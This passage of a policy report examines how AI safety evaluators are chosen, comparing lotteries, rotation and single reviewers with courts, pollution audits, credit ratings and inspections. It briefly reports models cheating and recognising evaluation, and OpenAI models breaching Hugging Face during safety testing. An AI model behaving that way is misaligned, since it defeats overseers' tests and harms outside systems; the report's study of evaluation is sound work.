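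In one set of experiments, systems that shared training data reliably failed the same people more often. Sharing an underlying AI model had mixed effects, which depended on how developers adapted it to each task. Two evaluators who share a tool may therefore still make fairly different mistakes if they use it differently, but someone would have to check whether they do.

### When AI models grade the answers

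Evaluators can also share tools without meaning to. Many use an AI model to grade the answers of the model they are testing, and the best graders come from a handful of companies. If these graders make the same mistakes, two evaluators with separate staff, funding and questions could still reach the same wrong result. The concentration index would not detect this shared dependence because it counts organisations.

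Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often AI graders err together. Each grader chose the better of two answers, and the researchers compared its choices with trusted ones. They then converted the average correlation between two graders' errors, *ρ*, into the number of independent graders that would provide the same amount of information:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

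Ten graders built from small open models had an average correlation of 0.21, so they were equivalent to about 3.5 independent graders. Frontier models were more accurate but shared more of their errors. The table gives results on 400 pairs of answers. The three frontier graders came from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the mixed group also included three Google models.

| Graders | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent graders |
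|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| Three frontier models | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six frontier and five small open models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The three frontier models all made the same error 7.7 times as often as chance would predict. Using different companies' models hardly helped, since frontier models from different companies shared about as many errors as Google's models did with one another. With a correlation of 0.56, even an unlimited number of such graders would be worth fewer than two independent ones.

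These findings don't mean that small models are better graders. A majority vote of the three frontier models was right 93% of the time, slightly more often than a vote of all eleven models in the mixed group. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed group was right 71% of the time and the frontier models 68%. An evaluator who wants the right grade should still start with the most accurate model, but agreement from a rival company's model should add little confidence.

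Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, got an even lower figure for nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Some of the sentences are ambiguous and people disagree about them too, so a few of the shared errors may be reasonable readings. But difficulty, as measured by human disagreement, explained little of the gap. Kohli also cites earlier work by Kim and colleagues on more than 350 language models. On some benchmarks, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

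A different kind of grader may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with "decision models", a cheaper and faster kind of AI grader. The two kinds made correlated errors too, and the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

Errors that graders share can make a safety test overstate or understate a model's abilities. *CulturalRiddles* (2026) found that AI graders shared about two thirds of their errors on riddles from many cultures. They jointly accepted 9.0% of the answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro that people had rejected, and 6.9% of those from GPT-5.5. They also rejected at least a quarter of the valid answers that differed from the expected one. In a test of dangerous knowledge, accepting wrong answers would make a strong model look more dangerous than it is. Rejecting valid but unexpected answers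 would hide a real ability, and the most capable models probably give such answers more often.

Some tests avoid this problem. SecureBio's virology test has fixed answers, and a hacking test can check whether the attack worked. AI graders matter most for open-ended laboratory plans and for long records of a model's behaviour, where specialists can't read everything. Hossain and colleagues recommend checking graders against a small set of trusted answers, which would let evaluators find errors the graders share before relying on their agreement.

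### What a single evaluator does better

A single evaluator can assemble expertise that ten small ones could not each assemble. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes the US government's TRAINS taskforce, which brings together experts from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, as well as the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. People who already work with classified information about weapons can recognise a dangerous answer that a private biologist might miss.

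Some tests are also expensive to build but cheap to reuse. The evaluation company EquiStamp told Axios that it had been asked to build a harder hacking test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. These flaws can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each, partly because hostile governments bid for them. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million, but a single evaluator could buy them once and use them to test every developer's models. Several evaluators would have to either buy separate sets or share one, and if they shared, their tests would no longer be independent.

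Having few evaluators also makes it easier to keep a model secret. Suppose each organisation that holds an unreleased model without its safeguards has a 2% chance of leaking it. Because a single leak is enough to expose the model, the risk rises from 2% with one such organisation to 18% with ten independent ones.

Consistency is also easier, because one evaluator can run the same tests on different developers' models. In June 2026 Ted Budd, a Republican senator, praised CAISI for publicly comparing the abilities of leading Chinese and American models. His office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) also calls CAISI's staff a trusted resource for leading American developers.

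Finally, a sole evaluator may be able to demand better terms. When several evaluators offer similar services, one that insists on three weeks and full access risks losing the work to another that accepts three days. But being the only evaluator gives little power if the developer can skip the review, as it usually can today. Governments can apply pressure that a private organisation could not, even one with a monopoly on testing. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners at first. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had made such a request before a launch.

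### Too much work for one reviewer

The concentration of patent suits in a few American courts shows what can happen when a reviewer receives too many cases. In 2015 the Eastern District of Texas received nearly half of all patent suits in the country. In 2017 the Supreme Court restricted where patent owners could sue, and many cases moved to Delaware. Researchers can therefore compare the same judges in busy and quieter periods, and see what happened to people whose cases had nothing to do with patents.

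In both districts, when patent cases crowded the judges' dockets, appeals courts overturned or sent back a larger share of those judges' other decisions. A separate court hears patent appeals, so the extra patent suits didn't also overload the appeals judges who reviewed everything else. The share of civil decisions that litigants appealed hardly changed, so a shift in which cases they appealed is unlikely to explain the result.

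The numbers are small, though, with 18 appeals in Eastern Texas and 158 in Delaware. The effect also varied between judges. In Delaware, Judge Leonard Stark's reversal rate more than doubled, while Judge Richard Andrews's fell. Both were finishing other civil cases faster than before.

Judge Albright in Waco had a worse record on appeal than two less busy judges in his district. In one criminal case he refused a man's request to withdraw a guilty plea without a hearing, writing only "DENIED". He later sentenced the man to 20 years in prison, and an appeals court criticised the unexplained denial. Albright may simply have cared less about such cases, since the effect was strongest among judges who had sought out patent work. An evaluator with one important client could likewise neglect other developers' models, even if its total workload was manageable.

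AI evaluators are under pressure from the number of models and the difficulty of testing them. Larger tests need more computing power, and Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly cheat and recognise when someone is evaluating them. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, wants outsiders to test models during training, because a misaligned model could already do harm inside the company. OpenAI's models breached the AI platform Hugging Face during safety testing, which supports his point. But an evaluator that tests every model at four stages of training instead of once has four times as many reviews to do.

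Giving all the work to one organisation doesn't have to overload it. If five evaluators merged and kept all their staff, they could move people to whichever model was most urgent, which separate organisations can't easily do. The danger is that a government might name one evaluator without giving it enough capacity to do the work. CAISI has only $10 million a year, about one eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). At the prices EquiStamp gave, twenty unpublished software flaws would cost a tenth to a fifth of CAISI's annual budget.

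### Political pressure

CAISI's experience in 2026 shows how easily a government can stop an evaluator from publishing its findings. On 9 June, The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they implemented the president's executive order on testing. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a fight inside the White House over who reviews the most powerful models and how much the public sees. On 30 June, Senator Budd wrote to two White House officials about the reported halt (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

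By November the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and no permanent leader. ABC News reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked CAISSI's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the administration could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry, while others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more money and influence.

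The centre still releases some information. On 24 November it asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), draft guidance about evaluation methods. Such guidance helps other evaluators, but it doesn't include the centre's findings on particular models. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government also declined to hand over key documents about its wider testing programme, despite a September agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them.

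If CAISI had been the only outside evaluator, one instruction would have ended independent public reporting on frontier models, but Irregular, METR and the British institute went on publishing. A pause in publication does not show that anyone changed a result, and there may be good reasons to keep some hacking results secret.

Having evaluators in several countries helps less if their access depends on companies in one country. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. Politico's sources were a senior American official and a person familiar with the matter (Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the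 next day (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026).

The American official said the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. That is a serious reason for a short delay if a model can find unknown flaws in American networks, but it does not explain why a close ally's testers should have to wait for the whole US review.

The request also offers an explanation other than evaluator shopping for Anthropic's refusal to let the British institute test Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had said the model was available only to a group of American organisations and that it was working with the US government to expand access. According to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026), the refusal had already raised fears in Britain that Washington alone would review frontier models.

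The restriction did not last long. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites an 11 October Telegraph report that the administration had reversed its request and that American developers could again give Britain early access. But while the restriction applied, one government's request was enough to threaten early access for what Bloomberg calls the world's best-funded government-backed AI body.

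### One court for patent appeals

The United States has used centralised review for patent appeals for more than forty years. Until 1982, regional appeals courts heard these cases. Some upheld patents much more readily than others, so litigants tried to get their cases into regions that favoured their side. Congress then created the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit and gave it nearly all patent appeals. The new court's judges could develop expertise in patent law, and trial courts across the country had one set of precedents to follow.

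Litigants could no longer shop among regional appeals courts, but they could still choose the trial court. In 1990 the Federal Circuit made this much easier by interpreting the law so broadly that patent owners could sue most companies in almost any federal district. This allowed Eastern Texas to attract many patent suits before the Supreme Court rejected the interpretation in 2017.

The Supreme Court often takes a case because regional appeals courts disagree about the law. Patent appeals go to only one court, the Federal Circuit, so such disagreements seldom arise, and a mistaken rule can last longer before anyone who can change it notices. The Supreme Court has corrected the Federal Circuit on other important questions. In 2006 it rejected the court's practice of almost automatically ordering infringers to stop, and in 2007 its rigid test for whether an invention is too obvious to patent.

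Diane Wood, a federal appeals judge in Chicago, proposed in 2013 that litigants should again be able to take patent appeals to regional courts. Other judges could then have tested the Federal Circuit's reasoning, but litigants would also have regained a choice of appeals court. It is hard to say which system produces better patent law overall, because the country has no second patent system for comparison and much else about patents has changed since 1982.

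The Federal Circuit also has protections that a sole AI evaluator might lack. It publishes its reasons, its judges usually sit in threes and can dissent in public, and the losing side has a strong motive to point out mistakes to a higher court. Even so, the 1990 ruling stood for 27 years. An AI evaluator that published nothing could repeat a mistake on every new model, and outsiders would have nothing to check.

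## Assigning reviewers by lot

The simplest way to stop parties from shopping for a reviewer is random assignment, which means picking each case's reviewer by lot from a pool of eligible reviewers. It can clearly deter people who want one particular judge, since patent filings in Waco fell sharply after the court there introduced a draw. It is harder to say whether random assignment also makes reviews more accurate, because the best evidence comes from pollution audits in India, where a lottery was one part of a larger reform.

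### How a draw works and how it comes undone

When reviewers are assigned by lot, somebody still has to decide whose names go into the draw, and somebody has to make sure that the reviewer drawn does the work. *Constitutional Case Assignment* (Macfarlane, 2024) examines the rules and orders on assignment in three federal districts, two in Texas and one in Florida. All three districts use draws, but their rules have exceptions that let judges, clerks or parties bypass the draw. Thorley describes similar gaps in state criminal courts.

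The organiser of a draw first decides who is in the pool. In the Northern District of Texas, a civil case filed in Dallas is assigned by draw to one of nine judges. In Amarillo, Judge Kacsmaryk has received every new case since September 2022, and he received 95% of the civil ones for three years before that. A draw is pointless when the pool has only one name. Whoever wrote the entry conditions for a pool of AI evaluators could get the same result less openly, for example by requiring a security clearance that only one evaluator holds.

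Next, the organiser removes anyone with a conflict of interest. A developer could exploit this step by giving the strictest evaluator a small consulting contract just before the draw. The organiser could prevent that by settling the list of conflicts before the developer submits its model, or by barring developers from hiring anyone in the pool.

The remaining reviewers must also be able to do the work. The criminal court of Nassau County, New York, has separate sections for sex offences, domestic violence, some drug crimes and drink-driving. A draw among the judges in a section is still fair, provided there is more than one. In AI, matching reviewers by expertise could leave only one candidate, because most risk domains have only one prominent private specialist.

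Lots can be weighted so that reviewers with more capacity get a larger share of the cases. For civil cases in Dallas, six judges have a 12% chance each, the chief judge 10%, and two semi-retired judges 9% each. Weights like these do no harm if the court publishes them and doesn't change them, but weights that respond to recent cases are riskier. In Harris County, Texas, a computer assigns each criminal case to the judge who has had the fewest, and draws lots only to break ties. A case with five defendants counts as five, so the judge who gets it may receive nothing more for the next 70 cases. A lawyer who noticed this could file during that period and be sure of avoiding that judge.

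Yearly quotas have a similar effect in the Southern District of Florida, where semi-retired judges leave the draw once they reach their quota. The clerk cited this as a reason the criminal case over Donald Trump's alleged retention of classified documents was more likely to go to Judge Aileen Cannon, who had ruled for him in an earlier dispute about documents from his home. Macfarlane objects that quotas cannot explain why another suit involving Trump had gone to Cannon that January, when the year had barely begun. Cannon may still have drawn three such cases in less than a year by chance, but outsiders can't easily tell because the district's practices are hard to determine.

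The draw may be less random than people think. Clerks often told Thorley that their courts assigned cases randomly when the method was only arbitrary, such as going by the day of the week, the defendant's surname or a repeating list. Lawyers can learn to predict these methods. Thorley recalls sitting in a courthouse with a lawyer he worked for, watching new assignments appear on a screen and waiting for the right moment to join the queue.

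Even a perfectly random draw fails if a party can repeat it. A Chicago law firm once filed several identical lawsuits, hoping one would reach a friendly judge so it could drop the rest. With twelve equally likely judges, one filing has an 8% chance of reaching a particular judge, and five filings have a 35% chance that at least one will. An AI developer could try the same thing by submitting nearly identical versions of a model.

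A public log would expose this. It should record the eligible names, the weights, the exclusions, the result of every draw, and any case that a party later withdrew. The organiser could also publish the list beforehand and pick the name with a number nobody could know in advance, such as the result of a later state lottery. Courts fall well short of this standard. Macfarlane had to phone the Western District of Texas to confirm that the 166 standing orders on its website were still in force. On the Northern District's website, she could not find two potentially relevant orders that appear in the court's own index.

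A case may still move to another judge after the draw. Judges in the Western District of Texas and the Southern District of Florida can transfer cases to each other by agreement. Some states let each party reject one judge without giving a reason. In court, the effects of this right partly cancel out because both sides have it. In an AI review, the developer may be the only party present, so a right to reject reviewers without giving a reason would always work in its favour. An organiser should therefore allow only challenges that state a reason, and have someone independent rule on them.

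The exception for related cases is the most awkward because there is a good reason for it. A judge who already knows a dispute can handle the next part faster than one who starts from nothing. But the exception also lets one draw determine who hears many cases. In New York, a series of suits about police stop-and-frisk searches went to one judge over fourteen years because lawyers, with that judge's encouragement, marked them as related. Dropping the exception would let parties withdraw a case and refile it for a fresh draw. A lottery for AI evaluators would need a rule on when an updated model counts as a new case. If every minor update did, developers could keep drawing, and if none did, one draw could determine who reviewed a company's models for years.

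These exceptions can matter more than the draw. Macfarlane counted 39 patent cases filed in the Western District of Texas in the month from 22 July 2022, three days before the court introduced its lottery, and Judge Albright received 14 of them. If all 39 had been drawn evenly among twelve judges, his chance of receiving that many would have been about 1 in 600,000, so several of the 14 probably reached him without a draw. Some may have arrived before the lottery took effect, and others may have involved patents already at issue in his cases. Ganglmair and colleagues, who left out related cases, put his share of new cases at only 11%.

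The table shows how much such loopholes would help a developer. It uses the four evaluators from the earlier example, who clear 5%, 10%, 15% and 40% of the dangerous models they see, and assumes that the developer knows these rates.

| How the model gets its evaluator | Dangerous models cleared |
|---|---|
| Fair draw | 17.5% |
| Developer disqualifies the strictest evaluator before the draw | 21.7% |
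| Developer draws twice and keeps the evaluator it prefers | 24.4% |
| Developer may reject the first name drawn | 25% |
| Developer disqualifies the strictest and may also reject a name | 30.8% |
| Developer picks the evaluator | 40% |

One disqualification and one rejection together give the developer back more than half of what it lost when it could no longer choose freely.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

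Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. A private auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and sends a report to the factory and the state regulator. Auditors must renew their certificates every two years, may not audit the same factory more than three years running, and can lose their certificates for false reports. But the factories chose and paid the auditors, and reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit. A proper audit at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

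Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this system for 233 of the 473 eligible factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. The experiment covered the audits of 2009 and 2010 and used two lotteries. The first chose which factories came under the new rules, so that the other 240 made a fair comparison. The second was part of the reform and assigned auditors to the 233 factories, with audit firms that had more certified teams receiving more factories.

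Three other things changed. A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these backchecks. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

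Near the end of the second year, the researchers arranged similar backchecks at a sample of factories under the old rules. Auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For airborne particles, they put 73% of factories just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, where the backchecks found only 19%. They reported 7% of factories as over the limit, while the backchecks found 59%.

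Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but did not disappear. Auditors still reported 39% of factories as just under the limit for particles, compared with 14% in the backchecks.

Factories under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. The regulator saves its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for extreme violations, so these factories risked the most from an honest report. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be chance. Part of the average difference also comes from a few extremely dirty factories under the old rules. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the difference shrank to 0.11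 standard deviations, though they had evidence that those readings were genuine.

Nobody knows how much of this the lottery achieved, because Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a single package. Their sample was too small to test each one separately. There is some evidence for two of the other changes, but none comparable for the lottery. When the accuracy bonus began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old rules. This comparison over time is weaker evidence than the experiment, but it suggests that the bonus had some effect of its own. Auditors who had recently been backchecked also became more accurate at factories under the old rules, perhaps because they realised that someone might check those audits too.

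Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform depended on the others. Backchecks would do little if factories could still choose their own auditors, because auditors known for leniency would still win customers. Assigning auditors by lottery would also do little if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring. This is plausible, but the study did not show it.

A companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), describes another trial run at the same time, in which government inspectors visited some factories about four times a year instead of twice. The inspectors cited more violations, but a preliminary analysis found no significant fall in pollution, which suggests that more checking is not always enough. The report recommends that the regulator adopt backchecks and fixed payments, and assign auditors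 at random every year.

The most important result for AI is that audit firms working under both sets of rules at once, as 15 of 34 did in the second year, reported more pollution at factories that had not hired them than at factories that had. The firms already knew how to measure pollution but lacked a reason to report what they found. A lottery with proper pay can fix that problem, but it can't help an AI evaluator that misses a dangerous ability because its prompts are poor or its access too short. Backchecks would also be harder in AI. In Gujarat, a backcheck meant sampling the same chimney or outlet again by the same standard method. AI has no method that everyone accepts, although a second team could at least rerun some of an evaluator's tests and see whether it got similar scores.

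### The plan to assign credit-rating agencies

American lawmakers came close to trying assigned reviewers on a much larger scale in 2010. Before the financial crisis, the banks that assembled mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave top ratings to securities that later collapsed. Later research supports the suspicion that money influenced ratings. A study by Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. Investors paid one agency, and the rated companies paid the other. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake.

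Senator Al Franken proposed that a board supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission choose which agency first rated each new structured security (a bond backed by a bundle of loans or other assets). Investors would have held most of the board's seats. The board could have chosen by lottery, rotation or some other method, and it could have considered an agency's past performance but not the issuer's preference. Issuers could still have bought further ratings from agencies of their choice. The Senate adopted his proposal as an amendment in May 2010 by 64 votes to 35.

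House and Senate negotiators then replaced it with a study. Section 939F of the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law passed that summer, required the SEC to examine the conflicts of interest and the alternatives, and then to set up an assignment system if it found one necessary or appropriate.

Opponents argued that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to improve. They also feared that investors would treat assigned ratings as officially approved and do less checking of their own. A board that wanted to reward accuracy would struggle to measure it, since it may take years to learn whether a rating was right, and a recession can make a careful agency look inaccurate.

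The first objection is strong against a pure lottery, which gives good and bad agencies the same amount of work. Gujarat's accuracy bonus might answer it, but the bonus relied on backchecks that took days, whereas a bond may take years to default. AI evaluation is closer to credit ratings in this respect. The worry about false confidence applies to AI too. If a public body assigned an evaluator, a customer might trust that evaluator more than its methods deserved.

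In a December 2012 report, the SEC's staff did not recommend an assignment system but suggested a public discussion, which the SEC held in May 2013. The SEC later tightened other rules, including those that separate a rating agency's sales work from its ratings, but still let issuers choose their agency. The assignment plan failed for political reasons before it was tested.

### How many reviewers a lottery needs

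The Fair Courts Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2023, would have required federal trial courts to ensure that no judge had more than a 25% chance of getting any particular case. Ganglmair and colleagues see their findings as support for a limit of this kind. But the lottery they studied cut Albright's share to about one in nine, so their findings do not show whether a 25% limit would be enough.

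That depends on how much a plaintiff loses by drawing the wrong judge. In the earlier illustration, a patent case was worth $62,500 before Albright and minus $125,000 before any other judge. If *ρ* is the chance of drawing him, the case is worth

187,500*ρ* − 125,000

dollars, which is positive only if *ρ* is above two thirds. Even the 50% cap that Anderson and Gugliuzza proposed would deter this plaintiff. But if the case were worth only minus $12,500 before the other judges, the plaintiff would sue at any odds better than one in six, and a 25% cap would not be enough. A group that challenges a government policy may be in this position, since a favourable order can be worth far more than the cost of a lost suit. So may an AI developer that can release its model whatever the evaluator concludes.

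The cap also sets a minimum size for the pool. With *n* equally weighted reviewers, each has a 1/*n* chance of being drawn, so keeping every chance at or below 25% takes at least four. With exactly four, each must have a quarter of the draw, so an evaluator with 10 staff has to take as many cases as one with 50. If one of the four has a conflict of interest, the other three each have a one-third chance, which exceeds the cap. The pool therefore needs at least four members who remain eligible after every exclusion, and more than four if larger evaluators are to take more cases.

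AI evaluation hardly meets this condition. Of the five kinds of testing described earlier, only attacks on safeguards had as many as four prominent outside testers, counting the British institute. Less prominent organisations could fill some of the gaps, if they are good enough.

A cap on the odds in each case is also harder to evade than a rule about the number of reviewers. Another bill from 2023 would have sent suits seeking nationwide orders only to divisions with at least two active judges. Macfarlane points out that a court could get round it by giving one judge all the civil cases and the other all the criminal ones. The Northern District of Texas already does something similar in Lubbock and two other towns, where cases officially go "by random draw" to two judges, but one gets all the criminal cases and 67% of the civil ones. This arrangement would break the 25% cap, as would Amarillo's,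 while Dallas would comply easily.

### The 2024 guidance for federal courts

Courts can also change their assignment rules without waiting for Congress. Shanor (2023), in *Submission of a Proposal to Adopt a Rule to Increase the Randomness*, written with the Brennan Center for Justice, asked the federal judiciary for a binding rule that would require courts to draw a judge at random from the whole district whenever a plaintiff wanted an order that reached beyond it. Two large districts with many divisions, the Northern District of New York and the Western District of Missouri, already drew from all their judges wherever a case was filed, which suggests that distance is not a decisive objection.

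The Judicial Conference instead issued non-binding guidance in March 2024. It recommended district-wide draws for suits over national or statewide policy and advised courts to avoid any practice that makes a case likely to reach a particular judge. Some judges and Republican lawmakers criticised the policy. Later that month, the chief judge of the Northern District of Texas told Congress that his colleagues had discussed it and that the "consensus was not to make any change" for the time being. The guidance therefore had no effect in Amarillo, which is part of that district and was the main reason for the guidance.

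Macfarlane had suggested a legal route that does not rely on a court's goodwill. The Northern District's rules leave assignment to its judges as a group, but the chief judge alone signed the order that gave Kacsmaryk every Amarillo case. She argues that such an order may be invalid without public notice, a chance to comment and a vote. Winning this argument might change little because, as she accepts, the judges could follow the proper procedure and vote for the same arrangement. She also sees reasons for direct assignment in some cases, including judges' expertise, workload and health.

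Senate leaders of both parties introduced rival bills in 2024, and the Democratic one would have turned the guidance into law. Neither passed before that Congress ended in January 2025. Later that year, the Supreme Court limited nationwide orders, which reduced what a plaintiff can gain from a sympathetic judge but did not change how courts assign cases.

The patent lottery in Waco shows how fragile a voluntary reform can be. The chief judge's order expired in December 2022, and it was unclear whether his successor would renew it. She renewed it the next day, and the lottery was still running at the end of 2024. By then the pool had shrunk from twelve judges to ten, because one had retired, another had stopped taking patent cases, and nobody had replaced them. A future chief judge could end the lottery with another order. A lottery that AI developers joined voluntarily would be weaker still,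 because a developer could leave after an unwelcome draw.

### What a lottery leaves in place

A lottery stops a party from choosing its reviewer, but the result still depends on which reviewer the party gets. Even a fair draw can assign an asylum seeker in San Francisco to a judge who grants nearly every claim or to one who grants almost none.

A lottery also keeps weak reviewers at work. Suppose ten dangerous models go to the four evaluators in the earlier example, whose mistakes are independent. If the developers choose, they all pick the evaluator that misses 40%, and at least one model is almost certain to get through. With a fair draw for each model, the chance is 85%. If a regulator sent all ten to the evaluator that misses only 5%, the chance would be 40%. A lottery is therefore better than letting developers choose, but worse than a good choice by somebody with no stake in the result.

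Choosing the best evaluator would be better than drawing lots, but it requires someone who knows which evaluator is best. A low miss rate isn't enough to show this, since an evaluator could achieve one by objecting to nearly everything. A lottery would eventually help identify good reviewers, but developers release too few frontier models for that to happen soon.

The draw also does not stop a developer from restricting the evaluator's time or access. The organiser would have to set the time, access and fee before the draw, much as the Gujarat researchers fixed the fee. Some proposals for AI call for paying evaluators from a pooled fund for similar reasons.

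In a domain with only two evaluators, drawing lots for tests may be more useful than drawing lots for evaluators. An organiser could follow Gujarat's example and pick a random fifth of one evaluator's tests for the other to repeat. If five of the results were wrong, the second evaluator would have a 67% chance of repeating at least one of those tests. The first evaluator would not know which tests would be repeated, so it would have reason to take care with all of them, and the developer would have no say in which results were checked.

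## Rotating reviewers

A reviewer chosen by lottery could still keep the same client for years. Rotation limits this by replacing a party's reviewer after a set time or number of reviews. The benefits its supporters expect depend on whether the rule replaces a person, a team or a whole organisation.

A reviewer who keeps returning to one company gets to know its staff and may find it harder to accuse them of anything. They may also stop looking closely at whatever was fine last time. Replacing the reviewer deals with both problems, and colleagues who stay can pass on what they know. But if everyone on the team trusts the developer's own statistics, a newcomer will probably learn to trust them too. An entirely new team is more likely to ask where the numbers came from.

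Neither change affects an organisation's hope of repeat business. An audit firm that swaps one partner for another still wants next year's fee, and a nonprofit evaluator that swaps its staff still needs access to the next model. Replacing the organisation after a fixed term, with no renewal, removes much of that hope, though some remains if the organisation can return after a break or sell the developer something else. Such a rule also does little to stop a reviewer from trying to please the next client. Gujarat's three-year limit on auditing the same factory did not stop auditors from falsifying readings for the factories that chose and paid them.

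### Restaurant inspections in Florida

Some of the best evidence on fading attention comes from restaurant inspections in Florida, where state inspectors arrive unannounced with a list of 55 possible violations. Jin and Lee (2014), in *A Tale of Repetition*, analysed 426,831 of these inspections, which 358 inspectors carried out at 60,976 restaurants up to 2010. Inspectors who were new to a restaurant reported 9.36 violations on average, 27% more than the 7.38 that returning inspectors reported.

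The number of reported violations jumps when a new inspector arrives, drops sharply on that inspector's second visit and then hardly changes. The average inspection finds 1.62 violations that the state classes as critical. The model predicts that the number of critical violations falls by 0.29 between the first and second visits and by only 0.013 between the second and third.

Jin and Lee propose two explanations. The first is that a new inspector checks everything, while a returning inspector concentrates on what was wrong last time. The second is targeted compliance, in which the restaurant learns what its inspector cares about and focuses on that. If the usual inspector is strict about bathrooms and relaxed about food temperature, the owner cleans the bathroom and neglects the fridge, and a new inspector who carries a thermometer finds plenty to report.

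If restaurants cater to their last inspector, the jump should be larger when the new inspector is much stricter than the old one, but if attention fades, there should be a jump whoever came before. Jin and Lee estimated each inspector's habits from all the restaurants that inspector visited, then controlled for the difference between the old and new inspectors. A new inspector still reported 13% to 18% more violations than the previous inspector would have found on a second visit. They conclude that attention accounts for 48% to 67% of the raw gap.

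They also credit targeted compliance, but they estimate that it played a much smaller role. When the new inspector was 65% stricter than the last, the restaurant's failure to prepare for the change added only 1.9% to critical violations and nothing to the other two categories.

Jin and Lee reject capture, in which inspectors gradually come to serve the restaurants they inspect, as the explanation. Restaurants had little to gain, since only 1.6% of regular inspections led to a fine and the average fine was $861. A separate branch of the agency set the fines, and restaurants could appeal. An owner willing to pay a bribe would also have offered it on the first visit. These arguments are stronger against bribery than against friendliness, because an inspector who likes the cook may overlook a dirty shelf without being paid. But friendship usually takes more than one visit to develop, and most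 of the drop happens by the second.

The agency might also have sent newcomers to the dirtiest restaurants, which would produce the same gap. Jin and Lee therefore looked at changes of inspector that followed retirements and new hires in the area, which no single restaurant could influence. They found much the same pattern. They also cite research by Short, Toffel and Hugill, who found that private auditors of labour standards in global supply chains reported more violations at workplaces they had not audited before.

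Kitchen inspectors in their first 30 inspections reported 18% to 27% more violations than experienced ones. They may not have been more accurate, since nobody checked the kitchens a second time. The newer inspectors' training may have been fresher, or they may have flagged problems whenever they were unsure, as less skilled radiologists seem to do.

If the gain is real, a rule has to replace reviewers very often to get much of it. Suppose an inspector's first visit finds 15% more violations than later ones. Replacing the inspector every *T* visits then raises the average number of violations found by 15/*T* per cent, compared with never replacing anyone. That is 7.5% for a change every second visit and 3% for every fifth. Jin and Lee simulated random assignment of inspectors within each district, which would raise the share of first visits from 27% to over 80%, and predicted 11% to 18% more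 detected violations. In their model, making every inspector as strict as the strictest one would have an effect 12 to 17 times as large.

### Banks with two supervisors

State and federal examiners often take turns inspecting American banks that hold a state charter, with 12 or 18 months between inspections. Both rate the banks from 1 (sound) to 5 (close to failure) under the same rules. The law sets the schedule, so a bank's condition doesn't determine which agency examines it next.

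Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, compared the ratings that banks received from federal and state supervisors who took turns examining them. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners, who later reversed some of the downgrades. Banks also reported worse loans, more capital and lower profits under federal supervision. State supervisors' leniency was associated with costly outcomes, including more bank failures and less repayment of government aid.

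Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. State supervisors gave more weight to the local economy, and some had fewer resources. Rotation between agencies therefore revealed a difference in thresholds that rotation within one agency would probably not have revealed.

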